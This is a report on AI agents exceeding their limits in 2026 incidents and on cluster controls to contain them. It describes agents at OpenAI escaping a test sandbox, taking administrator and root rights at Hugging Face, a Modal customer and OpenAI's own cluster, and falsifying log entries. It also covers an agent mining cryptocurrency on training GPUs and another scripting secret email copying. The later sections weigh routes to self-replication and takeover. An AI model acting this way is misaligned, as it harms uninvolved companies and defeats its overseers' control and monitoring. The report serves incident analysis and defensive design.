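People chose the targets of the breaches above, even where AI tools carried out much of the attack. In July 2026, AI agents taking a test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, though nobody had told them to attack it. They gained administrator rights both there and on OpenAI's own systems.

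Hugging Face published *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) on 27 July, and OpenAI published its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on 26 August. The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) released an outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, in which they reported on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

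### A test with impossible tasks

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit flaws in software. Each task gives an agent a target program, and the agent proves it broke in by retrieving hidden data called a flag. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests so that it could measure the models' full ability.

Tens of thousands of agents took part. Some used GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI sells a version of that model to customers. The agents that did most of the damage used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

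The test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. Some of these are probably impossible because nobody can exploit the flaw in the way the task requires. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. Agents with more time to work were also more likely to start probing their surroundings.

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access. But the agents had to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal package store that ran a program called Artifactory. Many agents used the same login to the store, which weakened the separation between them. The store could also fetch files from the internet, so the sandbox was less isolated than intended.

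In May, during training, agents started leaving notes for one another in the store. By 26 May they had reached the internet through it, and an OpenAI team had noticed some of this activity. On 26 June, agents used a flaw in the store to gain administrator rights through the shared login, then created their own accounts.

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that they didn't need to stop it. The agents kept working until their traffic overloaded the store on 4 July. While repairing it, responders found the unauthorised administrator account. They rebuilt the store, removed the shared login from new jobs and blocked the flaw.

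Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again at six minutes past midnight (UTC). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the earlier events as signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. OpenAI largely accepts this, and adds that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. The monitoring had worked in June, so better detection alone would not have prevented what followed.

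The following table shows the highest access the agents gained on each main system.

| System | Dates | Highest access | Main safeguard that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package store | 26 June, 13 July, 19 July | Administrator | Separate logins, and protection of the key that signs administrator credentials |
| A Modal customer's container | 9 July | Root inside the container | A login requirement |
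| Hugging Face's data-processing servers | 11 July | Code on 41 servers, root on at least one | Isolation of code hidden in uploaded files |
| Hugging Face's clusters | 11–12 July | Administrator-level view of one, privileged job in another | Least privilege for software credentials |
| OpenAI's Kubernetes cluster | 19 July | Cluster-admin | Isolation of the package store from the rest of the cluster |

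### A customer's exposed service on Modal

Modal is a New York company that rents out computing power, including GPUs. One of its customers had put a service online for CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks related to ExploitGym. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, said the customer had left the service open, so anyone on the internet could run code in its sandboxes.

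The agents gained root inside the customer's container, which was more access than the service was meant to give. They then used the container as a base for the attack on Hugging Face, sending requests through it, downloading files to it and, after stealing the necessary credentials, connecting it to Hugging Face's private network. Some of the traffic inside that network therefore came from a container that the customer, an uninvolved company, was renting from a third company.

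Bubna said that Modal's own platform was not compromised, and the OpenAI and METR accounts agree. The separation between Modal's customers apparently held. Under the shared responsibility models described earlier, the customer would normally have been responsible for protecting this service. But the case also shows that an attacker can use a correctly isolated tenant to attack others. A provider can probably detect such attacks only by watching for unusual outgoing traffic.

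The agents used somebody else's container without permission for several days, which is the closest the incident came to agents taking over rented computing power. OpenAI says they used it to relay traffic, run attack code and handle files. These tasks need very little computing power compared with running a large AI model.

Companies besides Hugging Face and Modal were also involved. In late July, OpenAI said its agents had broken into one account at each of four services, according to Khaleej Times' *How OpenAI's rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (2026), which carried reporting by Reuters. OpenAI said none of the other activity it had found was as severe or extensive as the intrusion at Hugging Face.

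### From one server to several clusters

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins that users had accidentally exposed in a public dataset, and posted them on the agents' message board. The next day agents uploaded files that exploited flaws in Hugging Face's data-processing software. They first obtained some of the servers' own credentials and later ran their code on the servers.

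One server's service account gave the agents access to a credential for the tool that manages Hugging Face's Kubernetes clusters. They could use it to list about 54 destinations. OpenAI's summary states that they gained "administrator-equivalent access" to one cluster, but the detailed account calls this access read-only. If it was read-only, the agents could see everything in that cluster but could not use this access to start jobs there.

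In another connected cluster, the agents did start a job with access to the underlying server's files and network, well beyond what an ordinary job needs. Admission control should have refused this unauthorised job. The agents went from running code on a single server to having administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

The credentials on an ordinary server gave access to much more important systems, as in the cluster takeover that Wiz described. The agents' main advantage was probably that they could make many attempts at once and quickly reuse each other's results.

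They also copied four private code repositories and a private 731-megabyte CyberGym file. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed related to the two tests, according to a Hugging Face summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

### The takeover of an OpenAI cluster

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, but the tests at OpenAI continued. On 19 July, agents used a published Linux flaw to escape from one of the package store's containers and gain root on the server running it. From there they obtained cluster-admin rights on a Kubernetes cluster that OpenAI ran in a public cloud.

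The agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also started jobs with access to the underlying server. They created network equipment in the cloud account that may have exposed part of OpenAI's internal system to the internet. Responders later removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

In a separate test that day, agents based on a third model found a signing key that earlier agents had stolen and left in the package store, and used it to make themselves administrators. The earlier agents had already stopped running, but the key they stole still gave access to agents that started days later.

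Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said in November that OpenAI had lost control of "a big chunk" of its computing infrastructure, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI's report supports the claim that agents had full control of a cluster. It doesn't give the cluster's size or describe agents taking over the much larger systems on which OpenAI trains and serves its models. Russell also said that the agents that attacked Hugging Face "came back" to attack OpenAI, but at least some of the agents involved on 19 July used a different model in a new run.

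### Who noticed the agents

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it uses a language model to sort through security alerts, and a combination of signals revealed the attack. The company cut off the agents' access, informed law enforcement and disclosed the incident on 16 July, without knowing whose agents they were.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only to ask, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with the package store. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. By then, the agents had gained control of the cluster and deleted some of the jobs they had created there.

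The next day OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them, and the companies realised they were investigating the same incident. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the same sequence from an OpenAI talk. OpenAI therefore discovered what its agents had done a week after Hugging Face had stopped them.

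An AI developer can read its agents' reasoning as well as their network traffic, which should help it notice when they misbehave. OpenAI had those records, and the agents discussed the attack openly in them. OpenAI later ran one of its own automated review tools on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions, but the tool was not running during the original tests.

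### Where the accounts differ

Hugging Face's interactive replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, starts at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, while OpenAI dates the intrusion to 11–13 July. The dates differ mainly because the replay includes the agents' work in the outside sandbox, and OpenAI's dates cover only Hugging Face's production systems.

The times for that sandbox are harder to reconcile. Dubach, citing Hugging Face's timeline, reports that the agents ran their first recovered root-level command there at 04:01. OpenAI puts the first confirmed root access to the Modal customer's container at 11:34. The earlier time is plausible because OpenAI records that an agent had shared full instructions for breaking into the service by 03:32. OpenAI may have confirmed the access from a later record.

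The totals also measure different things, and none is a count of successful break-ins. Hugging Face recorded 17,613 actions by the attackers. Wijk and colleagues counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, roughly 1,200 agents that used it and about 700 that joined the attack.

The two accounts also differ on motive. OpenAI's report emphasises that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce valid flags for any task, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

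The conclusion about the scorer seems more convincing, because it is based on the agents' reasoning as they worked and explains why they continued after obtaining the flags. Their reasoning also showed that they recognised the attack as outside their task. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined it, often because helping the other agents seemed useful.

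The accounts also appear to conflict over logs, which matters more for cluster security. Some agents learned to make the record show one command while the system ran another. Wijk and colleagues found such false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different logs, or OpenAI may not count small tests whose preparation was visible elsewhere in the record.

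The false entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests, but they acknowledge that they could have missed better-hidden ones. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and their review did not cover the takeover of OpenAI's cluster. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from their report, but they state that the report notes any removal important to their conclusions.

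### GPUs diverted from a training job

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by researchers in Alibaba's AI ecosystem, describes how an AI agent diverted some of the GPUs assigned to its training to cryptocurrency mining. The researchers trained the agent's model, ROME, to carry out work through software tools.

The developers discovered this through firewall alerts from Alibaba Cloud, which hosted the training servers, rather than from the training records. The firewall reported a burst of security violations, including traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining and attempts to reach internal systems. The developers first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside intruder. But the alerts kept returning, and when the developers checked the training records, they found that the alerts coincided with periods when the agent was using tools and running code.

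In one run, the agent had also opened a connection to an outside machine that could let traffic bypass the firewall's usual protection. Its instructions had not called for this or for mining. The paper attributes both to reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model tries many actions and is rewarded for success. This explanation is plausible, but it leaves open why training would have rewarded mining, which does not obviously help with an assigned task.

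The agent did not need administrator access or a second job. It used the GPUs of a training run that people had approved, so the job looked normal in the scheduler. A pre-launch check would probably have accepted it too. The agent's network traffic, which the cloud provider could see from outside, revealed what the agent was doing.

ROME's developers and its cloud provider belonged to the same corporate group, which may have made the incident easier to investigate. A developer that rents from a neocloud would need the provider to watch for suspicious traffic, report it and keep records precise enough to compare with the developer's own.

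The technical report does not quantify the mining, and nobody outside the project appears to have examined the logs. The case is therefore good evidence that an agent can misuse the computing power it already has, but it provides little information about how often this happens or how much an agent could use before somebody noticed.

### Smaller incidents and newer disclosures

OpenAI found smaller examples when it searched old training records after July. In one, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but its tools did not allow this. It discovered that its browser was running with root rights and used them to give itself root access. It then changed the time, and the training system rewarded the result.

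Such rewards may help to explain the larger incident. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more frequent during one of the training runs that produced its research model. Many agents had encountered a missing tool or a broken connection, and some had learned that working around it was rewarded. A developer could reduce the problem by giving the browser fewer rights and ensuring that training tasks never reward an agent for exceeding them.

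In September, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour and a new system for reporting them, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* reported another case, in which agents used a public wiki as a message board.

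On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI suspects, but is not certain, that the behaviour came from training the model to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. The case involved neither administrator access nor a takeover of computing power.

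Some researchers object to calling any of this behaviour "rogue". Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Gulf News that the agents did what OpenAI had trained them to do, in sandboxes with "extremely lax" security. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, who works at the security company SentinelOne and sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, considered the Hugging Face incident a case of negligence.

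A shared login, an unpatched server and the decision to let the June test continue all made the incident possible. But the agents also found several previously unknown flaws, so a competent security team that followed every published recommendation might still have had an incident, though probably a smaller one.

OpenAI's later experiments suggest that the agents' instructions also matter. When it gave models the instructions and software used in its commercial products, their tendency to attack systems outside the test fell by a factor of more than 100 in some runs. These results are preliminary and come from the company responsible, and instructing an agent not to do something is a weaker safeguard than denying it permission to do it.

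### Controlled tests of network attacks and self-replication

Controlled tests measure what agents can do when asked to try, while incidents show what they did under particular, often badly recorded conditions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, built a simulated company network in which taking full control requires 32 steps. It estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

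In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs. No earlier model had completed it in AISI's tests. By May the best result was 6 of 10. With so few runs, a difference at least this large would occur in about 37% of such comparisons even if the true success rate had not changed, so the tests alone are weak evidence of an improvement between April and May.

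Even the lower rate is high enough to worry a defender, because an attacker can try more than once. If each run has a 30% chance of success and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 97%:

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

The agents at OpenAI shared their discoveries, so they did not work independently. Sharing could make success more likely than calculated with the formula, but it could also lead many agents to repeat the same mistake.

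The simulation was easier to attack than a real network because no staff were actively defending it and the agent was not penalised for setting off alarms. The agent also started with access to the network and instructions to attack it. AISI's result is therefore evidence that a model can connect many steps into a complete takeover, but not that it would choose to do so or escape notice.

AISI has also tested the abilities an agent would need to copy itself. *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025) divides these into obtaining money and computing power, copying model weights, running the copy on new machines and keeping it running, and tests them with 86 tasks in 20 groups. Given ten attempts at each task, the best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded on more than half of the tasks in 15 of the groups, but in only nine when counting just the hardest versions.

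Models did fairly well at renting machines from cloud companies and at copying weights that had only simple protection. They had more trouble with the identity checks that some providers require, and with setting up copies that could keep running when something went wrong. AISI reported in December 2025 that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025.

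These tests used separate, simplified tasks, so a model that does well on most of them might still fail to combine them. But the results are out of date and probably understate what current models can do. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is far weaker than the models of late 2026, and the agents at OpenAI overcame security considerably more realistic than that in the simplest versions of these tasks.

### Would rogue agents take over a neocloud?

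In September, Ilya Sutskever warned that rogue agents would try to take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves. He urged neoclouds to greatly strengthen their security and asked companies whose models are good at cybersecurity to help them, Asianet Newsable reported. The table below breaks his prediction into steps and gives the closest evidence for each.

| Step | Closest evidence | Type of evidence |
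|---|---|---|
| Escape from a developer's test environment | OpenAI's agents reached the internet | Real incident |
| Gain administrator rights at another company | Their intrusion at Hugging Face | Real incident |
| Break into a neocloud | Human testers crossed between customers at one provider | Outside test, without AI agents acting alone |
| Obtain a model to run | Models copied weights in AISI's tests | Simulation |
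| Use GPUs for an unapproved purpose | ROME's mining on GPUs already assigned to it | Real incident |
| Keep copies of itself running there | Models struggled with this in AISI's tests | Simulation |

The ClusterMAX results support what Sutskever said about weak security, and the agents at Hugging Face quickly used credentials with excessive rights. Hugging Face isn't a neocloud, but it runs Kubernetes clusters in public clouds and had its own security team. Some of the smaller providers in the ClusterMAX tests were probably easier targets.

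There is less evidence about what agents would do after breaking in. None of the incidents above involved an agent running a copy of itself on somebody else's GPUs. OpenAI's agents wanted a better test score, and administrator rights helped them pursue it. Running more copies could also help with many goals, since extra agents can do more work, and the existing agents already recruited one another for their projects. An agent could therefore seek more computing power for copies of itself without any desire to survive. This is an inference from the agents' behaviour, and nobody has observed an agent taking that step.

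To run a copy of itself, an agent would also need its model's weights. During a test, the agent's sandbox normally contains its tools, while the model runs on separate servers. Root access to the sandbox therefore doesn't provide the weights. The agent would have to break into the servers that hold them and copy them out unnoticed.

It could avoid this difficulty by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Such a model would not be an exact copy, and the best ones were somewhat behind the leading closed models in autumn 2026, but it might be good enough to continue the work. Using a stolen key to a commercial model, as in the LLMjacking cases, would be even easier, but the developer could revoke the key at any time.

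Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce the risks of new technologies, told Gulf News that an agent could also rent GPUs, or use a customer's machines without the customer noticing. For an agent with money, renting would be less conspicuous than an attack, and a provider with weak identity checks might never learn that its customer was a program.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. Taking over one badly protected neocloud is a much smaller task, so Sutskever's prediction could come true even if Amodei's is greatly exaggerated. Both men run companies whose importance grows with the perceived power of AI, though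 Amodei was also arguing for a slower pace that would restrict his own company.

One of the outside investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the July incident a major warning shot and possibly "the last one we get". Whether it is the last depends partly on whether developers keep the ability to turn their agents off. On 12 July, many of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped at once because their runs at OpenAI had ended. They included all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues had identified, and activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply. The investigators could not establish why the runs ended.

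The agents had root access on another company's servers at that moment, but the models controlling them were still running at OpenAI. If the models had been running on a neocloud's GPUs, ending the test would not have stopped them, and the neocloud would have had to find them itself.

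## Controls on administrator rights and on starting jobs

In most of the incidents above, an agent or intruder had a credential that the system accepted, and no later check stopped what they did with it. A cluster can put every request to start a job through several checks, so that a stolen key alone isn't enough to start one. The table lists nine of these checks, roughly in the order they would apply. "Developer" means the AI company that rents the cluster.

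| Check | What it stops | Who must run it | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate identity for each agent | One agent acting under another's name | Developer | Shared logins |
| Short-lived credentials | Later use of a stolen key | Developer, and the provider for its own tools | Theft of the key that signs new credentials |
| Narrow permissions | Access to systems the task doesn't need | Whoever runs the control plane | A right to change permissions |
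| Admission control | Jobs with forbidden settings or unreviewed code | Whoever runs the control plane | A way to start programs without the scheduler |
| Quota | One agent taking too many GPUs | Developer for each agent, provider for each customer | Splitting the work among accounts or clusters |
| Human approval above a threshold | Large jobs that nobody has considered | Developer | Approvers who agree without reading |
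| Fresh machine | Programs, keys and notes left by earlier jobs | Developer between jobs, provider between customers | Shared storage that outlives the machine |
| Restricted outbound network | Copying weights out, contacting outside machines | Developer, and the provider at the cluster's edge | A permitted service that passes traffic on |
| Records the requester can't alter | Hiding a job afterwards | Somebody other than the requester | Deleting records too soon, or never reading them |

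### Identity and credentials

Each agent needs its own identity, separate from that of the researcher who started it. The developer can then see which agent made a request and can cut off that agent without stopping the others. Many of OpenAI's agents shared a login to the package store, which made both harder.

Companies often lose track of such identities. In *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, Saul (2025) warns that AI systems create service accounts, keys and tokens that never appear in the inventories security staff use during an incident. Saul, who leads the AWS team that helps customers respond to attacks, advises companies to give every identity a human owner who understands its purpose, and to test in advance how to revoke it. Without an owner, nobody may be able to tell whether an unusual overnight request is legitimate.

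A credential should also expire within minutes or hours, and software should issue new ones until the task ends. Permanent keys tend to stay valid long after they should have been replaced. GitGuardian, which sells tools for detecting leaked credentials, found that 64% of the valid ones it detected in 2022 still worked in January 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (2026).

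Short credential lifetimes work best against thieves who store or sell keys. If the stolen model keys that Wiz tracked had expired after a day, they would have stopped working before the heavy traffic began. Short lifetimes are less effective against fast intruders. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* cites research by the security company Elastic, in which attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. A one-hour credential could still have most of its hour left then. Expiry also doesn't stop an intruder who has the key that signs new credentials, as agents at OpenAI did in July.

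The developer can revoke a credential early, but it has to find every credential the intruder holds. Buildkite, whose service runs jobs that build and test software, recently began letting its customers' administrators cancel one type of token for a whole organisation at once. According to Buildkite's *Revoke OAuth access for your organization*, personal access tokens, open browser sessions and the tokens of the programs that run the jobs keep working. An administrator who takes only this step might therefore leave the intruder with a valid credential.

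Disconnecting one server may not be enough to contain an AI agent, because an agent often has access to several tools and services. Participants in a May workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) discussed this problem, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The workshop report calls for more work on containing an agent through its permissions, which would mean withdrawing its access everywhere instead of isolating one machine.

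### Permissions, admission control and quotas

Once the cluster has identified who is making a request, it checks what they are allowed to do. An agent that runs experiments might need to submit jobs to one project, read that project's data and cancel its own jobs. It rarely needs to see other projects or the cluster's stored passwords.

In May, CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, published guidance on AI agents with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies strongly recommended against giving agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, according to TechTarget's *News brief*. They also warned of "privilege creep", where rights gradually build up because people add permissions for new tasks and never remove the old ones.

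In Kubernetes, anyone who may start a workload in a namespace can normally run it under any service account in that namespace. If an administrator has left a powerful account there, an agent with permission only to start jobs can also use that account's rights. It is safest to give agents a namespace that contains no such account.

Admission control then examines the job itself. It can reject a program that nobody has reviewed, or a job that requests access to the underlying server's files and network. Kubernetes has built-in rules against such access, and Slurm lets administrators add their own checks at submission. A simple rule like this should have blocked the privileged jobs that agents started at Hugging Face and OpenAI, as long as the agents could not switch it off.

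Administrators have to decide what happens when the checking software fails. Some Kubernetes checks run as separate programs, and an administrator can configure the cluster to accept jobs when such a program doesn't respond. This keeps research going during a fault, but an intruder who can overload the program can then start jobs it would have rejected. The check also doesn't stop somebody who starts programs through remote login. SchedMD warns that programs started this way can run outside Slurm's control.

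A quota limits how much an accepted job may use. Slurm can limit both the number of GPUs in use at once and the total GPU-minutes, but it doesn't apply these limits unless administrators turn on enforcement. The standard Kubernetes quota limits how many GPUs a namespace can request at any one time but not its total GPU-hours, so a developer needs other software to limit total use.

### Approval by a second person

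Jobs above a certain size should also need approval from a person who did not request them. The approver should see which agent requested the job, who owns the agent, what code the job will run, and how many GPUs it will use and for how long. This is similar to Google's rule that a colleague must approve an engineer's temporary rights, but it covers individual jobs rather than a person's access.

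The approval threshold has to apply to an agent's total GPU use across all its jobs. Otherwise, an agent that needs approval to use 64 GPUs could avoid it by submitting eight jobs of eight GPUs each. Several agents could also split the work this way, and the agents at OpenAI have coordinated on a much larger scale.

A second AI agent is a poor substitute for the human approver. Many agents joined the attack on Hugging Face to help the others, and a reviewing agent built on the same model might approve a request in order to help the agent that made it. An agent can still usefully summarise the request or point out anything odd.

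### Limits on a running job

Starting each job on a fresh machine prevents one job from leaving something on the machine for the next, but a job can still leave something in a system the machines share. At OpenAI, the package store remained after the agents' separate sandboxes were gone, along with whatever the agents had left in it. A developer therefore has to clean or rebuild both the machines and everything they share.

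Data centres should block outbound connections except to a short list of approved destinations. This would probably have stopped the mining by ROME, the agent that diverted GPUs from its own training, because miners usually have to communicate with other computers to earn anything. The list needs careful checking because a single entry can make the block ineffective, as the package store did at OpenAI. A package store that staff fill in advance doesn't need an internet connection, but researchers have to wait for staff to add any missing packages.

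Logs can reveal an unauthorised job, though they can't stop it. On 30 November, CISA recommended keeping security logs on a separate, tamper-protected platform, according to MeriTalk. The most useful record of an agent's action comes from the system that received the request, such as the job scheduler. If an agent falsified its own record, as some of OpenAI's agents did, that would not change a log that the scheduler writes and sends elsewhere.

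Companies also need to keep logs long enough to cover delays in detecting incidents. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* compares several such delays with the 90 days that companies typically keep logs. Anthropic took 72 days to discover that a model had sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia, and OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach. Google needed about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had broken into three companies. The 30-day minimum in NVIDIA's requirements for AI clouds would have been too short in all three cases.

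Someone also has to act on suspicious activity in the records. SANS, a security training organisation, describes a typical attack, based on one against an unnamed AI company, in which the intruder started new workloads and stole service account tokens. Alerts fired but reached nobody on call. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems says that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to shut down a production system takes an hour. He therefore favours removing whatever an attacker could use, including long-lived credentials that nobody can justify.

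### Rights to withhold from an agent

Some rights let an agent bypass all the other checks. For example, an agent that can change permissions can give itself any right it lacks, so its original limits hold only as long as it chooses to keep them.

This right is also dangerous because its effects can outlast the agent. An intruder with a stolen service identity can sometimes grant rights to a second identity or add a new key, so revoking the first identity doesn't end the access. Eurasia Review's *The Global Cloud Has A Revocation Problem* describes such a case at ConnectWise, whose backup service had access to its customers' Microsoft accounts. The attackers tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customers' systems, and Microsoft found added credentials and changed permissions in some of them. ConnectWise could disable its own connections, but it could not verify what remained in every customer's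 system. OpenAI faced a similar task in July with the administrator accounts its models had created.

If an agent can approve its own request, a two-person rule no longer requires a second party. The developer also has to prevent indirect self-approval, for example by ensuring that the agent can't create a second account with approval rights, edit the list of approvers or read an approver's credentials.

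An agent that administers the scheduler has both of these powers and more. A Slurm administrator can raise limits and change job priorities. Slurm's prolog scripts, which check each server before a job starts, can run as root, so anyone who can edit them may be able to run any program on every GPU server. A Kubernetes cluster administrator can remove the cluster's admission rules.

Developers may still want agents to help run their clusters, since much of this work is repetitive. An agent can do most of this work without administrator rights. It can propose changes for a person to review and apply. For routine repairs, it can use a tool that accepts only a few commands, such as restarting a named server, much like Google's safe proxies.

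### An illustrative request for 64 GPUs

Suppose an agent may use up to 8 GPUs for 4 hours, or 32 GPU-hours in total. It decides that its experiment would go faster with more and requests 64 GPUs for the same 4 hours, which comes to 256 GPU-hours. The numbers are invented. The request meets the checks in this order:

1. The agent presents a credential in its own name that is valid for another 40 minutes. The cluster accepts it.
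2. The agent has permission to submit jobs to its project, so the request passes.
3. Admission control finds a reviewed program and no request for access to the underlying server. The request passes again.
4. The quota allows 8 GPUs, and the agent wants 64. The cluster refuses, and the job never enters the queue.
5. The cluster sends a record of the refusal to a log that the agent can't change, and the agent's human owner receives a message.

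The agent can now run its experiment on 8 GPUs or ask for approval. If it submits eight jobs of 8 GPUs each, the cluster accepts one and refuses or delays the other seven, because the quota counts all of the agent's jobs together.

Now suppose the agent has found an administrator's credential. It raises its quota to 64 and submits the job again. Every check works as designed, and the cluster starts the job. For the next 4 hours the agent uses 56 more GPUs than anyone agreed to, or 224 GPU-hours in total.

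The scheduler's list would show an ordinary job within its limit. The best remaining evidence would be the log entry for the quota change, provided that the cluster had already sent a copy elsewhere, since the agent could delete an entry stored only locally. An alert on every change to an agent's quota would reveal the problem in minutes and would rarely interrupt anyone, because people seldom make such changes.

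The provider can refuse to supply more machines than the developer has ordered, but this might not help, because the agent is using machines that the developer already rents. The agent could also start its program directly on the servers, which would leave no entry in the scheduler's list.

### Comparing the provider's meter with the scheduler

A developer can look for work outside the scheduler by comparing the scheduler's records with an independent measurement. For example, suppose that in one day the provider's meter shows 10,000 GPU-hours of activity on a developer's cluster, while the scheduler has recorded jobs totalling 9,400. The missing 600 GPU-hours equal 25 GPUs running for the whole day:

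10,000 − 9,400 = 600 = 25 × 24

The meter has to measure activity, because a bill based on rental time would show 12,288 GPU-hours a day for a 512-GPU cluster even if every GPU were idle. The provider can estimate activity from each server's power draw, which it can read through the BMC or the power equipment in the racks.

A gap of 600 GPU-hours may be harmless, because health checks and the scripts that run between jobs also use the GPUs. Spread evenly over 512 GPUs, the gap would be about 70 minutes each. The developer should therefore compare the figures server by server. If two servers with eight GPUs each were busy all day without a recorded job, they would account for 384 of the 600 hours. The other 216 would come to about 26 minutes for each of the remaining 496 GPUs, which maintenance might explain. Somebody should then examine the two servers.

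Comparing individual servers also prevents errors from cancelling out. The scheduler counts all the time a job reserves its GPUs, even if some of them are idle. In a cluster-wide total, this idle time could hide unrecorded work on other servers.

The meter must be outside the tenant's control because anyone with root on a server, including the agent with the stolen administrator credential, can stop or falsify the monitoring software that runs there. The agent would find it much harder to alter a power reading that the provider takes from separate equipment that the developer's administrators cannot access.

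The provider's own staff might also be running the unapproved work, so the developer should keep its own copy of the meter readings and the scheduler's records. On a managed cluster, the provider runs both the scheduler and the meter, and someone with sufficient rights there could alter their records to match. The developer then also needs its own list of approved jobs to check them against.

The list of approvals is also needed to check jobs that went through the scheduler. In the 64-GPU example, the meter and the scheduler would match, and only the list would show that nobody had approved the job. None of these comparisons would have detected ROME's mining, because it took place inside an approved job.

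Renting from several owners makes all of this harder. An agent with a limit of 8 GPUs on each of three clusters can use 24 unless the developer keeps one central quota. Owners may also meter in different ways, and adding up their figures can hide a problem. Suppose the first cluster's meter shows 10,000 GPU-hours and its scheduler 9,400, so 600 hours are missing from the scheduler's records. A second cluster's meter shows 8,000 and its scheduler 8,500, because some jobs left their GPUs idle. The combined totals are 18,000 metered and 17,900 scheduled, a difference of only about 0.6%.

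In an emergency, the developer must also cut off an agent separately at each owner, and each may hold part of the evidence. Participants in NIST's workshop stressed that responders need clear responsibilities across vendors, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. If one of the owners is a reseller, the meter the developer needs may belong to a company it has no contract with.

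### The ten practices of October 2026

On 16 October, three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices that include many of these checks. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision. It calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, because a recent executive order requires that term in official communications, as ExecutiveGov explains.

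The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take and that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. An event that could easily have become an incident is a "near-miss". If an outsider caused the behaviour by hiding instructions in material the agent read, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it isn't an SI control incident. This distinction matters little for cluster security, since admission control should refuse a dangerous job whether or not someone instructed the agent to start it.

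The table below lists the practices by stage, with examples from the agencies' text and from a summary by lawyers in National Law Review.

| Stage | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls. 2. Build readiness among staff | Least privilege, single-use machines, lists of permitted network destinations, drills |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Test and secure the monitors | Watch the model, its software, the host and the network; keep agents away from the logs |
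| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Limit and shut down undesired activity | Keep time-stamped logs that resist tampering; stop the affected agents automatically and pause similar ones |
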